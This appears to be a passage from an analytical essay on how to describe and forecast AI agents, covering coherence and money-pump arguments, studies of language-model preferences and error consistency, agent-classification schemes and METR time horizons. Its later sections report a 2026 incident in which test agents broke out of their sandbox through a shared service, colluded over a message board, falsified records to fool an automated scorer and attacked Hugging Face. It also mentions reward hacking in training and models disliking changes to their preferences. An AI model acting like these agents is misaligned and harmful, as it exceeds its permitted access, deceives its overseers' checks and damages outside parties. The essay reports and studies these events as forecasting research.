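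*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (Foster, 2026) describes an agent as pursuing a goal under bounded resources, whereas an ordinary computer process executes a program. Foster traces problems such as runaway resource consumption to the lack of suitable concepts in computer science, and proposes that engineers treat an agent's resource budget as a basic part of its design. This could help them build agents, but his description doesn't specify how large the budget is or how an agent behaves when resources run short, so a forecaster would have to supply both.

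Other researchers do derive predictions, whether or not they use the term "bounded rationality". Given an agent's failure rate and the maximum length of its goals, Richens and colleagues calculate how much it must know about its environment. Bellot and colleagues assume in their main results that the agent chooses ideally, but they still calculate exactly which future choices an observer can rule out. Both groups state their assumptions precisely enough that someone could prove they don't apply to a given system. But Richens's limits are on the agent's performance, and Bellot's main results put no limit on its computing power, so neither set of results can be used to predict how an agent's choices would change if it had half as much time to think.

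## Whether more capable systems behave more like ideal agents

Developers keep giving AI systems more computing power, memory and time. If the systems become more like ideal agents as they improve, a forecaster could use the ideal model for advanced systems even though it fits today's systems badly. One well-known argument for expecting systems to change this way starts from the claim that anyone with inconsistent preferences can be led into a guaranteed loss through a series of individually attractive trades.

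### A money pump with three offices

Suppose a company's three directors vote on where to rent an office. Alice ranks the station first, then the harbour, then the mill. Bob ranks the harbour first, then the mill, then the station. Carol ranks the mill first, then the station, then the harbour. Two of the three prefer the harbour to the mill, two prefer the mill to the station, and two prefer the station to the harbour.

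The company rents the mill. A landlord offers to move it to the harbour for a £1,000 fee, and the board accepts by two votes to one. He then offers a move to the station, and finally one back to the mill, for the same fee each time. If a majority thinks each move is worth the fee, the board accepts both offers. The company is then back in the mill and £3,000 poorer, and the landlord can repeat the cycle, which economists call a money pump.

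An agent needs more than a lack of cycles to count as an expected utility maximiser. According to a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, an agent's choices maximise expected utility exactly when its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The board breaks this condition.
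- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a 10 percent chance of A to a 10 percent chance of B when the other 90 percent is the same.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

According to the argument, an agent that breaks any of these conditions can be exploited. Developers, market competition and eventually AI systems that improve their successors will tend to remove this weakness, so advanced systems will meet the conditions and act as expected utility maximisers. Omohundro, who described the chess robot that resists being turned off, gave an early version of this argument.

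### Whether every inconsistency is exploitable

The forum post *There are no coherence theorems* disputes the first premise. The theorem above connects the four conditions with expected utility but does not cover exploitation. Another theorem that supporters cite concerns strategies that leave an agent worse off, but it assumes completeness. Money-pump arguments are meant to show that agents who violate the conditions can be exploited, but they rely on further assumptions about how the agent chooses.

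Completeness is the condition most in doubt. Suppose a graduate has offers from an orchestra and a law firm, and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, an extra £10 a year from the law firm should make her prefer it. If she still prefers neither, she has a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

Someone could try to exploit this by offering her two swaps, first the law firm's offer with the £10 for the orchestra's, and then the orchestra's for the law firm's offer without the £10. She has no preference for or against either swap, so she could make both and end up £10 worse off, but she doesn't have to. She can avoid the loss by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Under this policy she may still take the orchestra's offer, but will then refuse the law firm's lower one. The policy protects her without requiring her to form a preference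 between the two jobs. It does require her to remember what she has turned down and to look ahead, since she could otherwise reach a point where every remaining option is worse than one she gave up.

Because of this difference, a forecaster who assumes that she maximises expected utility will wrongly expect a tiny bonus to break any tie.

One reader of *There are no coherence theorems* commented that its author would have to argue more compellingly against completeness. Others objected that the title depends on a narrow definition of a coherence theorem, and offered a simple theorem of their own. If an agent names the price it would pay for every possible swap, and no series of swaps can drain its money, then its preferences contain no cycles. The theorem is valid, but it rules out only cycles, and an agent that can price every swap already has nearly complete preferences. The two sides disagree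 less than the title suggests, since some of the critics also doubt completeness and agree that a case for AI risk needs a separate reason to think that AI systems will have goals.

Suppose a hospital program will pay £1 to remove any risk of a patient's death, whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a trillion. The program violates continuity and may spend its money badly, but nobody has shown how to lead it into a guaranteed loss.

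### Whether advanced systems would remove the weakness

Even a real weakness may not be worth fixing. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a landlord who owns all three offices will discover how the directors rank them and use this to take £3,000 from the company. The expected loss is £30, so if changing the voting rule costs £500 in legal fees, the company is better off keeping the current rule. Consistent preferences also wouldn't stop the landlord from lying about the rent, and most real exploitation relies on false information, threats or unequal power.

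Consistency has other drawbacks. Time an agent spends removing cycles from its preferences can't be spent learning to detect lies. Exact maximisation also takes too much computation in any realistic setting, though an approximation may be feasible. An AI system with cyclic preferences may not choose to build a consistent successor. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent successor has to lack one of these preferences. A successor that lacks the preference for C over A might pay to swap C for A, which the original system would consider worse than wasting the money.

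Companies compete with each other, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic preferences. Democracies also compete, and their preferences change with each election. These cases show that organisations can succeed despite exploitable preferences, but they are weaker evidence about AI because developers can test and retrain a system far more often than anyone redesigns a board.

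Coherence arguments still support the claim that systems face pressure to become more coherent. If a system trades with people all day, its developers will probably notice and remove the preference cycles that people find, though others may remain. In the title of her post on the subject, which appears in Alignment Forum's *Coherence Arguments*, Katja Grace makes a similarly modest claim that the arguments imply "a force for goal-directed behavior". To predict anything from this force, a forecaster has to estimate who could exploit the system, how often, and what it would cost to prevent.

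She also has to limit what the preferences can be about, since every policy maximises some utility function over whole histories. For example, the board's three swaps are consistent if the directors enjoy moving.

### Consistent preferences in language models

Researchers have also tried to measure whether preferences become more consistent as models improve. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models pairs drawn from 500 written outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property, and had each model choose between them by replying "A" or "B". They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

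They then fitted a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome *x* as a random number with an average μₓ and a spread σₓ. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76 percent of the time. A good fit means that one noisy ranking accounts for most of the choices.

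The fit improved with scale, which the researchers mostly measured by scores on a general knowledge test. In the largest models, preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes, compared with the 25 percent expected if a coin toss decided each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results.

Another test used 20 small scenarios to examine whether models value situations as means to ends. In each scenario, two starting situations led to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities, such as a 70 percent and a 20 percent chance of the good ending. Larger models came closer to valuing the starting situations as means to the endings. This pattern disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities. Finally, the models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save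 from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

These results are evidence against the view that the models' answers are a random collection of opinions, but they don't show that the models meet the four conditions. Because the models had to answer "A" or "B", the experiment couldn't detect preferential gaps. Mazeika and colleagues took more decisive choices as a sign of completeness, but the test for a gap is whether adding a small bonus to one option breaks the tie. The low rate of cycles doesn't rule out exploitation either, because a money pump needs only one cycle. There are about 20.7 million triples among 500 outcomes, so even a rate of 0.1 percent would leave around 20,000 cycles.

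As models got larger, their choices between $1,000 now and more money later moved away from the usual ideal, which is to discount by a fixed percentage per month. The choices increasingly fitted a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. Suppose an agent divides the value of money by one plus the delay in months. It values $1,000 in twelve months at 1,000/13, or about 77, and $1,500 in thirteen months at 1,500/14, or about 107, so it prefers to wait for the $1,500. If it applies the same curve a year later, it values $1,000 now at 1,000 and $1,500 in one month at 750, so it takes the $1,000. Someone could therefore charge it a fee to switch to the later payment and another to switch back. An agent that discounts by a fixed percentage never reverses its choice in this way.

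Greater consistency didn't come with a general preference for power either. Larger models tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, and their moderate preference for non-coercive power didn't change with scale. They were also more averse to futures in which their own preferences had reversed, which resembles the convergent subgoal of preserving one's goals. Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show current models actively resist such changes.

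It is also unclear whose preferences the method measures. For comparison, the researchers had one language model answer as various American politicians and used the same method to derive the politicians' utilities. A model can therefore give answers that fit a utility function while playing a role, and a good fit doesn't show whether it would keep the same preferences in another role.

Later studies repeat the basic result but question its meaning. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, in four areas such as countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4 percent of the choices set aside for testing, and at least 88.9 percent for every model and area. The researchers then used the rankings in behavioural experiments and report a "utility-behavior gap". *Superficial Beliefs in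 LLM Decision-Making* (2026) cites earlier work that found large differences between the preferences models state and those they reveal in their choices, and that apparent consistency depends strongly on how researchers ask. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a model's questionnaire answers to predict its actions, even when those answers are consistent.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, used a stricter test. They asked models for numbers, such as how much a person would pay for an item. If someone would pay £30 for a lamp and £20 for a clock, she should be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus £10. They concluded that no single utility function faithfully summarises the models' answers. The models were judging another person's preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about their own. Still, expected utility requires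 consistent judgments of how much better one thing is than another, and the result shows that a model can lack these even when it ranks things consistently.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) gives evidence against the assumption that a model's preference cycles are only noise around one ranking. It tests strong stochastic transitivity. Under this rule, a model that chooses A over B 90 percent of the time and B over C 60 percent of the time should choose A over C at least 90 percent of the time. Language models' choices violated this rule, and the order and labels of the options didn't explain the violations.

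The paper's claim that every model with randomly varying utilities obeys the rule is too strong. The version that Mazeika and colleagues fitted can violate it, because some outcomes can have noisier utilities than others. If A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with spreads of 0.3, 0.3 and 10, the formula gives A over B 99 percent of the time and B over C 54 percent, but A over C only 58 percent. The violations therefore rule out a single ranking with equal noise, but not the model in *Utility Engineering*. The paper's other claim, that several underlying rankings predict the choices better than one does, would challenge that model more directly.

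### Whether failures become more consistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask what happens when models fail. A system that consistently pursued the wrong goal should go wrong in the same way each time, while a confused one should go wrong in different ways. They split the error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

where bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ between attempts. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error.

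Suppose a question has four options, and a model always gives the same wrong answer. All its error is bias, so its error-incoherence is 0. A second model is right half the time and otherwise picks one of the three wrong answers at random. If we score answers by squared distance, its error is 1, its squared bias is 1/3 and its variance is 2/3, so its error-incoherence is 0.67. (The main results for multiple-choice questions use a logarithmic version, which gave a similar pattern.)

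The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. They answered multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, fixed problems in real software, and answered questions about AI safety. The researchers generally collected at least 30 samples for each question.

The models' errors were less consistent on questions where they reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions also tend to be harder, so Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but errors were less consistent in the longer half. Giving models a larger reasoning budget had a much smaller effect and usually made errors more consistent.

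The results for model size were mixed. On easy general knowledge questions, the errors of larger Qwen3 models were more consistent. On the hardest questions, they were slightly less consistent or showed no clear trend. In another experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that minimizes a mathematical function step by step. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, which means they learned the goal sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

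Critics replied that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were at least as consistent as smaller models'. In the Gemma 3 family, errors became more consistent with size on four of five groups of questions and slightly less consistent on the hardest group. The critics also argued that the small networks' bias came from a lack of skill, so the experiment doesn't show what a skilled system with a wrong goal would do. Hägele and colleagues now describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent", which fits the evidence better than a general claim in either direction.

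The measure also differs from the coherence that the money pump concerns. A broken program that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, meaning its errors are perfectly consistent, while a highly reliable system can score near 1 if its few errors vary. For a single software test that an agent passes with probability *p*, the error is 1 − *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)² and the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), so the error-incoherence is *p*. The score therefore rises from 0.1 to 0.9 as the agent's pass rate rises from 10 to 90 percent. Some of the rise with ability may thus result from how the measure is calculated, although an agent that improves across many tests can also score lower if its remaining failures are on tests it never passes.

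The conference abstract for *The Hot Mess of AI* used the term "incoherence" for the measure. The current version uses "error-incoherence", which is less likely to confuse readers.

The experiments don't establish the cause either. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question controls for the question's overall difficulty, but perhaps a short chain of reasoning can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can justify any of the four. In that case, the questions would produce the pattern whichever model answered them. Another possible cause is that a model may lose track of its instructions during a long task. A researcher could test this by repeating the instructions just before the point where the model usually goes wrong.

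The inconsistent failures in these results are evidence against a skilled system with one stable wrong goal, which would usually know its best option and take it every time. But the evidence is weak, because a system with a hidden goal would gain little by giving wrong answers to science questions. If it behaved well during tests to avoid detection, its errors would show nothing about the goal. Error-incoherence also depends on how people use a system. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers and the bias stayed the same. Averaging ten answers from the second model in the example above would reduce its error-incoherence from 0.67 to 0.17.

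All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and the later studies closest to this one don't settle whether error-incoherence on long tasks rises or falls in newer models. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) ran three newer models three times on each software problem. Gemini 3 Pro solved 69 problems in all three runs and 7 in only some, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT 5 varied more. Three runs are too few to estimate bias and variance well, and comparing rival models doesn't isolate the effect of ability. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) predicts that variance will make up a growing share of error as models get larger, but it measures this for single words or parts of words, not for completed tasks.

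### Three things called coherence

People use "coherence" to mean having consistent preferences, making consistent errors, or keeping to a long task. A system can have any one of these without the others. The board with the three offices has cyclic preferences, but if its directors always vote the same way, it makes the same mistake every time. It could also complete a factory that takes ten years to build. A language model may rank 500 outcomes with almost no cycles, yet write a different faulty program on each attempt at the same task, or stray from the task halfway through.

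Time horizons, the lengths of task that models complete half the time, have grown quickly, which is good evidence that models can stick with longer tasks. To finish such a task, a system must at least avoid undoing its own work. But two systems with the same time horizon can differ in error-incoherence. Suppose one has a 50% chance of succeeding at each task of a given length, while the other always succeeds at half of these tasks and always fails at the rest. If we score only success or failure, the first has an error-incoherence of 0.5 and the second has 0. The time horizon also doesn't show whether either system would pay the landlord's fees.

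An agent can also make inconsistent errors while pursuing a goal with determination. *Reliability Scales Inversely* describes how a language model's random choice of one word becomes part of the text it continues from, so later steps inherit the mistake. An agent might similarly pick one of four wrong aims at random at the start of each run and pursue it competently for a week. Another agent might blunder into one of the same four results at random. Both would have an error-incoherence of 0.375, because the measure compares only the results. To predict whether an operator could interrupt the agent on the third day, a forecaster needs to know which of the two it is.

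## What a description of an AI agent must specify

"It has purposes and understands the world" doesn't help an operator predict whether she could interrupt an agent on its third day of work. The examples so far suggest eight things she would need to know:

- which system counts as the agent
- what its goals are and how far into the future they reach
- what information it has, including any false beliefs
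- what actions it can take
- how much computing power, memory, time and money it has
- how often it fails at each kind of task
- which other agents and barriers it meets
- how further training may change it

Each item belongs on the list because two systems can differ in that respect alone and behave differently.

### Programs that differ in one respect

Whether "the AI" in the hospital scheduling example from the first section will change tonight's roster depends on its tools. A language model that can only write text may suggest a change but won't make one, while the same model with a tool for publishing rosters might. The number of copies also matters, because if the hospital runs twenty, one per ward, several may try to book the same spare nurse, a conflict that wouldn't arise with a single copy.

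Two goals can differ only in the time span they cover. Suppose calling in extra staff tonight would cut tomorrow's average wait by ten minutes, but would make the average wait three minutes longer on each of the following five days because the staff would be tired. A program with the goal of short waits tomorrow calls them in. A program with the goal of minimizing the sum of the daily averages over all six days doesn't, because the sum would rise by five minutes.

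A scheduling program will give a shift to a nurse who retired last month if its staff list still includes her. When two nurses call in sick, a program that can hire agency staff will hire two replacements, while one that can only rearrange existing staff will move two nurses from another shift.

The effect of resources can be calculated. Suppose one roster in 10,000 covers every shift without overtime, and the program tries rosters at random. It has about a 5 percent chance of finding such a roster with 500 tries a night, and is practically certain to find one with 500,000.

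Two programs with the same overall success rate can differ greatly in skill. Each may produce a usable roster on 95 percent of days, but one fails at random and the other fails on the eighteen days a year around public holidays. On Christmas Day, the first has a 5 percent chance of failing, and the second will almost certainly fail.

Other agents matter when they need the same resources. A program with sole use of three agency nurses can wait until morning to book them, but one that shares them with another ward's program does better to book the evening before. Barriers can also change behaviour. If a manager rejects every roster that gives a nurse less than eleven hours' rest, a program that needs the manager's approval does better to stop proposing such rosters.

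Finally, two programs may be identical today, but the hospital retrains one every month on a score for filled shifts. If the scoring software counts a nurse on call as present, the retrained program may learn to fill gaps with nurses who are at home.

A forecaster needs answers only for the items that would change her forecast, but she has to measure or set them beforehand, because limits invented afterwards can fit any behaviour. Sometimes two numbers about the agent are enough, as in Richens and colleagues' theorem.

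### What existing schemes leave out

One scheme in the AI safety literature breaks goal-directed agency into six traits, each a matter of degree. The agent understands that it is part of the world (self-awareness), considers many possible sequences of actions (planning), and judges them by their outcomes (consequentialism). It is sensitive to effects far away or far in the future (scale), works as a whole towards the plan it judges best (coherence), and changes the plan when circumstances change (flexibility).

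The scheme is useful because a system can have some of these traits without the others. A question-answering system might have a detailed model of the world that doesn't include itself, or it might never plan. Such a system could be highly intelligent and still not seek influence over anything. The scheme also distinguishes between any goals a system has and the goal its designers select it for. A system can serve its designers' goal without having that goal itself, just as an insect can contribute to a complex colony without understanding what a colony is.

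The six traits describe how an agent pursues goals, so they don't determine which goals it will pursue. An agent that has all six and wants to remain under human control may never seek power. The traits also don't specify the agent's access, its budget or the barriers around it.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, describes AI agents along four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is how much the agent can affect its surroundings, goal complexity is how complicated its goals are, and generality is how many domains it can work in. Each dimension has its own scale. The autonomy scale adapts the levels used for self-driving cars and starts with a system that can act only as its user dictates.

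Kasirzadeh and Gabriel combine the four dimensions into "agentic profiles" and draw up profiles for AlphaGo, Waymo's self-driving car, ChatGPT-3.5 on its own and Claude 3.5 with tools, taking care over which system counts as the agent. They designed the scheme to help governments and companies decide how much oversight a system needs, and it suits that purpose. Its main gap for prediction is that it covers the complexity of an agent's goals but not their content, so an agent that repairs security flaws and one that exploits them could have the same profile. The four dimensions also leave out how many copies are running and what further training will do.

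Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, concentrate on skill. They score an agent's whole run on a task from 0 to 1 on each of five criteria:

- whether it responds to relevant changes in context and ignores irrelevant ones
- whether it keeps track of facts over a long session
- whether it combines its tools well
- whether it changes strategy after a failure
- whether it monitors its own progress

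The paper's main hypothesis is that agents with the same overall score can have different profiles, and that these profiles predict different failures in use. The paper leaves the experiment to future work, but its proposed tests include giving an agent tasks that can't be solved, to see whether it notices. The five scores don't cover the agent's goals, so they wouldn't distinguish an agent that notices the problem and reports it from one that notices and cheats.

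All three schemes start from a system that someone has already picked out as an agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions whether advanced AI will be a single agent. He expects a growing collection of services, such as translation, design and AI research itself, with agents as one kind of product among many. Even if each service rationally pursues a limited goal, the collection need not maximise any utility function, as the example of the three directors choosing an office showed. Drexler argues that AI can have very broad abilities without a general-purpose agent, and that such agents would offer no compelling advantage over services.

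Agency can also be split within a single task. A driver who uses a navigation program supplies the destination and does the driving, while the program supplies the map and the plan. To predict what "the AI" will do in such an arrangement, a forecaster has to find out which part supplies the goals, the information, the plan and the power to act.

Drexler shows that a single agent isn't the only possibility, but not which possibility developers will choose. They now sell systems that browse the web, write and run code, and work on long projects. This suggests that customers see more value in agents than Drexler did, although most of these agents still do limited tasks on request. Drexler also leaves open how services behave when combined. He says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour in such a collection need further study, and describes collusion between AI systems as fragile and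 easy to disrupt. The Hugging Face incident, discussed below, tests that claim.

### A description with stated limits

The time horizon is far narrower than any of these schemes, and much easier to test. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs an AI system on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results:

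*p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*).

Here *p*(*t*) is the system's probability of success on a task that takes people time *t*, and *b* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability is one half, so *h* is the time horizon.

Suppose *h* is 16 hours and *b* is 1. The system then succeeds at half of the 16-hour tasks, 80 percent of the 4-hour tasks and 94 percent of the 1-hour tasks. For an employer who needs 80 percent reliability, it is therefore a 4-hour system. These hours are the time the tasks take people, and the system may take much more or less.

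This description specifies the tasks, the success rate and the measure of difficulty. It applies to a model with particular tools and a particular budget. It doesn't cover what the system does when it fails or how it behaves outside those tasks.

The time horizon supports forecasts that can turn out wrong. According to Levine, it has doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and faster recently. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) gives a horizon of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. For Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, the seven-month trend implied a horizon of 60 × 2^(9/7), or about 146 minutes, but METR's figure was 320. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) describes a later correction to the method that lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even a full 20 percent cut would leave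 256 minutes, so the trend's forecast was much too low. In the January table, the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

The next jump in time horizon was to 16 hours or more, METR's estimate for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026). METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A system's curve is hard to locate without enough tasks on which the system often fails. Suppose the longest tasks take eight hours, there are ten of them, and *b* is 1. A system with a 16-hour horizon should solve 6.7 of them on average, and one with a 32-hour horizon should solve 8. A single lucky or unlucky result could make one look like the other. To separate them, METR would need more tasks that take people several days, and it would have to pay skilled people to do them. METR also described its June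 2026 figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cyber-security tasks. In each task, an agent receives a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden code. Most of the agents involved in the break-in ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale.

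OpenAI intended each agent to work alone and without the internet. But the agents shared a service for installing software, and some found a way to leave messages for each other there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents used this message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

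Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete in the intended way, and they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours, they had worked out how the hidden codes were generated, but they believed the scoring program would read the record of their work and reject a code obtained by other means. According to METR, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check how codes were obtained, so the agents could have submitted them and passed.

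OpenAI's technical report gives a somewhat different motive, describing the agents as trying to find or steal solutions. METR's account fits the evidence better, since agents that could already generate the codes had little use for solutions. The difference matters for prediction because an agent looking for an answer has a reason to stop when it gets one, but these agents carried on.

### What each description would have predicted

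Suppose a forecaster in early July knew only that OpenAI was about to test capable agents with goals. If she accepted the argument for convergent subgoals, she could have expected some of them to seek extra access and information. Some did, which counts in favour of describing them simply as capable agents with goals.

But she would have expected the same of every agent in the test, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands. If there were 20,000, only about 6 percent used the message board and 3.5 percent joined the attack. The bare description doesn't explain why those agents took part and the others didn't.

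The task explains much of the difference. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22 percent, had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. An agent could reach its goal without cheating only if its task was solvable.

OpenAI also gave the agents different amounts of reasoning, in some cases far more than its products allow, and those with more were more likely to join the board. Because OpenAI set these amounts itself, this is fairly good evidence that the extra reasoning contributed to their joining.

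Contact with other agents seems to have mattered even more. METR found that of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90 percent joined in. This doesn't show how much the contact itself changed them, since agents usually found the board because they were already looking for ways to cheat. But a forecaster who knew an agent was on the board could have been much more confident that it would join than one who knew only its model and task. She still couldn't have been certain, because at least one agent declined on the grounds that the activity was malicious.

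A description of an AI agent must specify whether the agent includes the software around the model. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model attacked systems outside its task, first with the brief instructions it uses for research and then with the instructions and surrounding software of its products. The product setup could reduce the rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary, and its report names ChatGPT's software in one passage and that of its coding product Codex in another. But if the effect is that large, "the model attacks outside systems" isn't a useful prediction unless it specifies the software around the model.

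Some of the agents' behaviour would have surprised a forecaster who knew all this but assumed that each agent cared only about its own score. Several agents collected information for the others by running experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs. They did this partly because they had little to lose. They believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway, and agents acting as recruiters looked for others that had almost used up their budgets. Training may explain the rest. OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and believes that this habit spread to situations without it.

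The agents' deceptions also provide evidence about their goals. They tried to falsify the record of their actions, and at least 7 percent of the runs that METR examined contained some falsified actions, mostly obvious small tests. Yet they discussed these plans openly in their written reasoning and showed no interest in hiding it. Their stated aim was always to fool the automatic scorer, never a human. This fits agents trying to pass a test better than agents trying to escape human control. However, written reasoning isn't a perfect guide to motives, and METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse runs that were too long for people to read. METR found that this model's analyses often favoured the agents.

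The incident also shows that a forecaster can't assume thousands of agents will act independently just because their designers intended them to. It doesn't refute Drexler's claim that collusion is easy to disrupt, because he accepts that some conditions make collusion easier. These agents were mostly copies of one model, had similar tasks and shared a service, all of which made it easier for them to cooperate.

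### What anyone could have known beforehand

Anyone who has read two long reports about an event can easily write a description that predicts it. The 93 percent, the 90 percent and the factor of 100 all come from analysis done after the attack, so no forecaster could have used them.

Other facts were available earlier. ExploitGym had warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. According to OpenAI's timeline, on 8 May an agent in training that couldn't complete a task without the internet tried to break through the same software service. Within days, other agents were using the service to leave each other notes, and by 26 May some had used it to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the service as a message board, and the staff on call advised that there was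 no need to stop it. In early July, the agents' activity made the service crash, and OpenAI discovered that they had gained administrator access.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI concedes that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, but says the leaders in charge of incident response didn't grasp the significance of the message board.

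By 7 July, someone with all this information could have predicted that agents with impossible tasks would try to get out through the shared service and contact each other, since agents had already done both. The best reason to doubt it was that OpenAI had just rebuilt the service and closed the known gaps. The new barriers soon failed, and agents were exchanging messages within about twenty hours of the first runs. Hardly anyone could have predicted which company they would break into or how, because that depended on undiscovered flaws and on passwords that happened to be exposed online.

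One incident can't establish how well such descriptions work in general, especially one that people study because something went wrong. OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of events, and METR didn't examine whether it was part of a wider pattern. The events of May and June suggest that attempts to get around the limits were fairly common, and that only the scale and the damage were unusual. OpenAI's review supports this, as it found that such attempts became more frequent over part of the research model's training, in which agents sometimes received a reward for working around a broken task.

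### Systems that nobody has built yet

Critics may object that requiring eight specifications makes it impossible to forecast future AI, just when forecasts would be most useful. OpenAI's staff could look up how many agents they were running and what those agents could access, but nobody can look up these facts for a system that doesn't exist yet.

A forecaster who doesn't know what kind of test a company will run can still make conditional predictions. Suppose she thinks a test has a 50 percent chance of leading to an attempted break-out if the tasks are impossible and the agents can contact each other, and a 2 percent chance otherwise. If she thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company will run the first kind of test, the overall probability is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.02, or about 16 percent. If she thinks there is only a 5 percent chance, it is about 4 percent. Someone who disagrees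 with the total can see whether the dispute is about how the agents behave or about what the company will do. The company can also act on the prediction by removing impossible tasks or cutting the connection between agents.

When the unknown is a number, a forecaster can give a range. Suppose the time horizon was 16 hours in March 2026. If it keeps doubling every seven months, it will reach about 170 hours two years later, or roughly a month of full-time work. If it doubles every four months, the pace Anthropic gives in *When AI builds itself* (2026), it will reach about 1,000 hours, or half a year. This range excludes horizons of two days and ten years, provided that the true doubling time is between four and seven months. Checking the forecast will require METR or someone else to have long enough tasks.

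Some forecasts may need few details because they hold across most of the possibilities. Tarsney's result about near-absolute power is an example, although it assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. A forecaster can predict an event without knowing the agent's exact goals, budget and barriers if the event's probability stays between 70 and 90 percent across every combination she considers plausible.

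This approach has drawbacks. A range of 2 to 50 percent may be too wide to guide a decision, and narrowing it requires guessing how much weight to give each condition. A conditional prediction also goes untested if its condition never occurs. For example, if every company isolates its agents perfectly, nobody will learn whether the 50 percent was right. A forecaster who makes many conditional predictions can also claim success by pointing to the few that came true, unless she recorded them all beforehand.

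The most serious loss is that a forecaster can vary only the conditions she has thought of. In April 2026, if she were forecasting the behaviour of agents in separate test environments, she might have varied their skill, their goals and the strength of each barrier, but still assumed that every agent worked alone. She would then have left out the message board.
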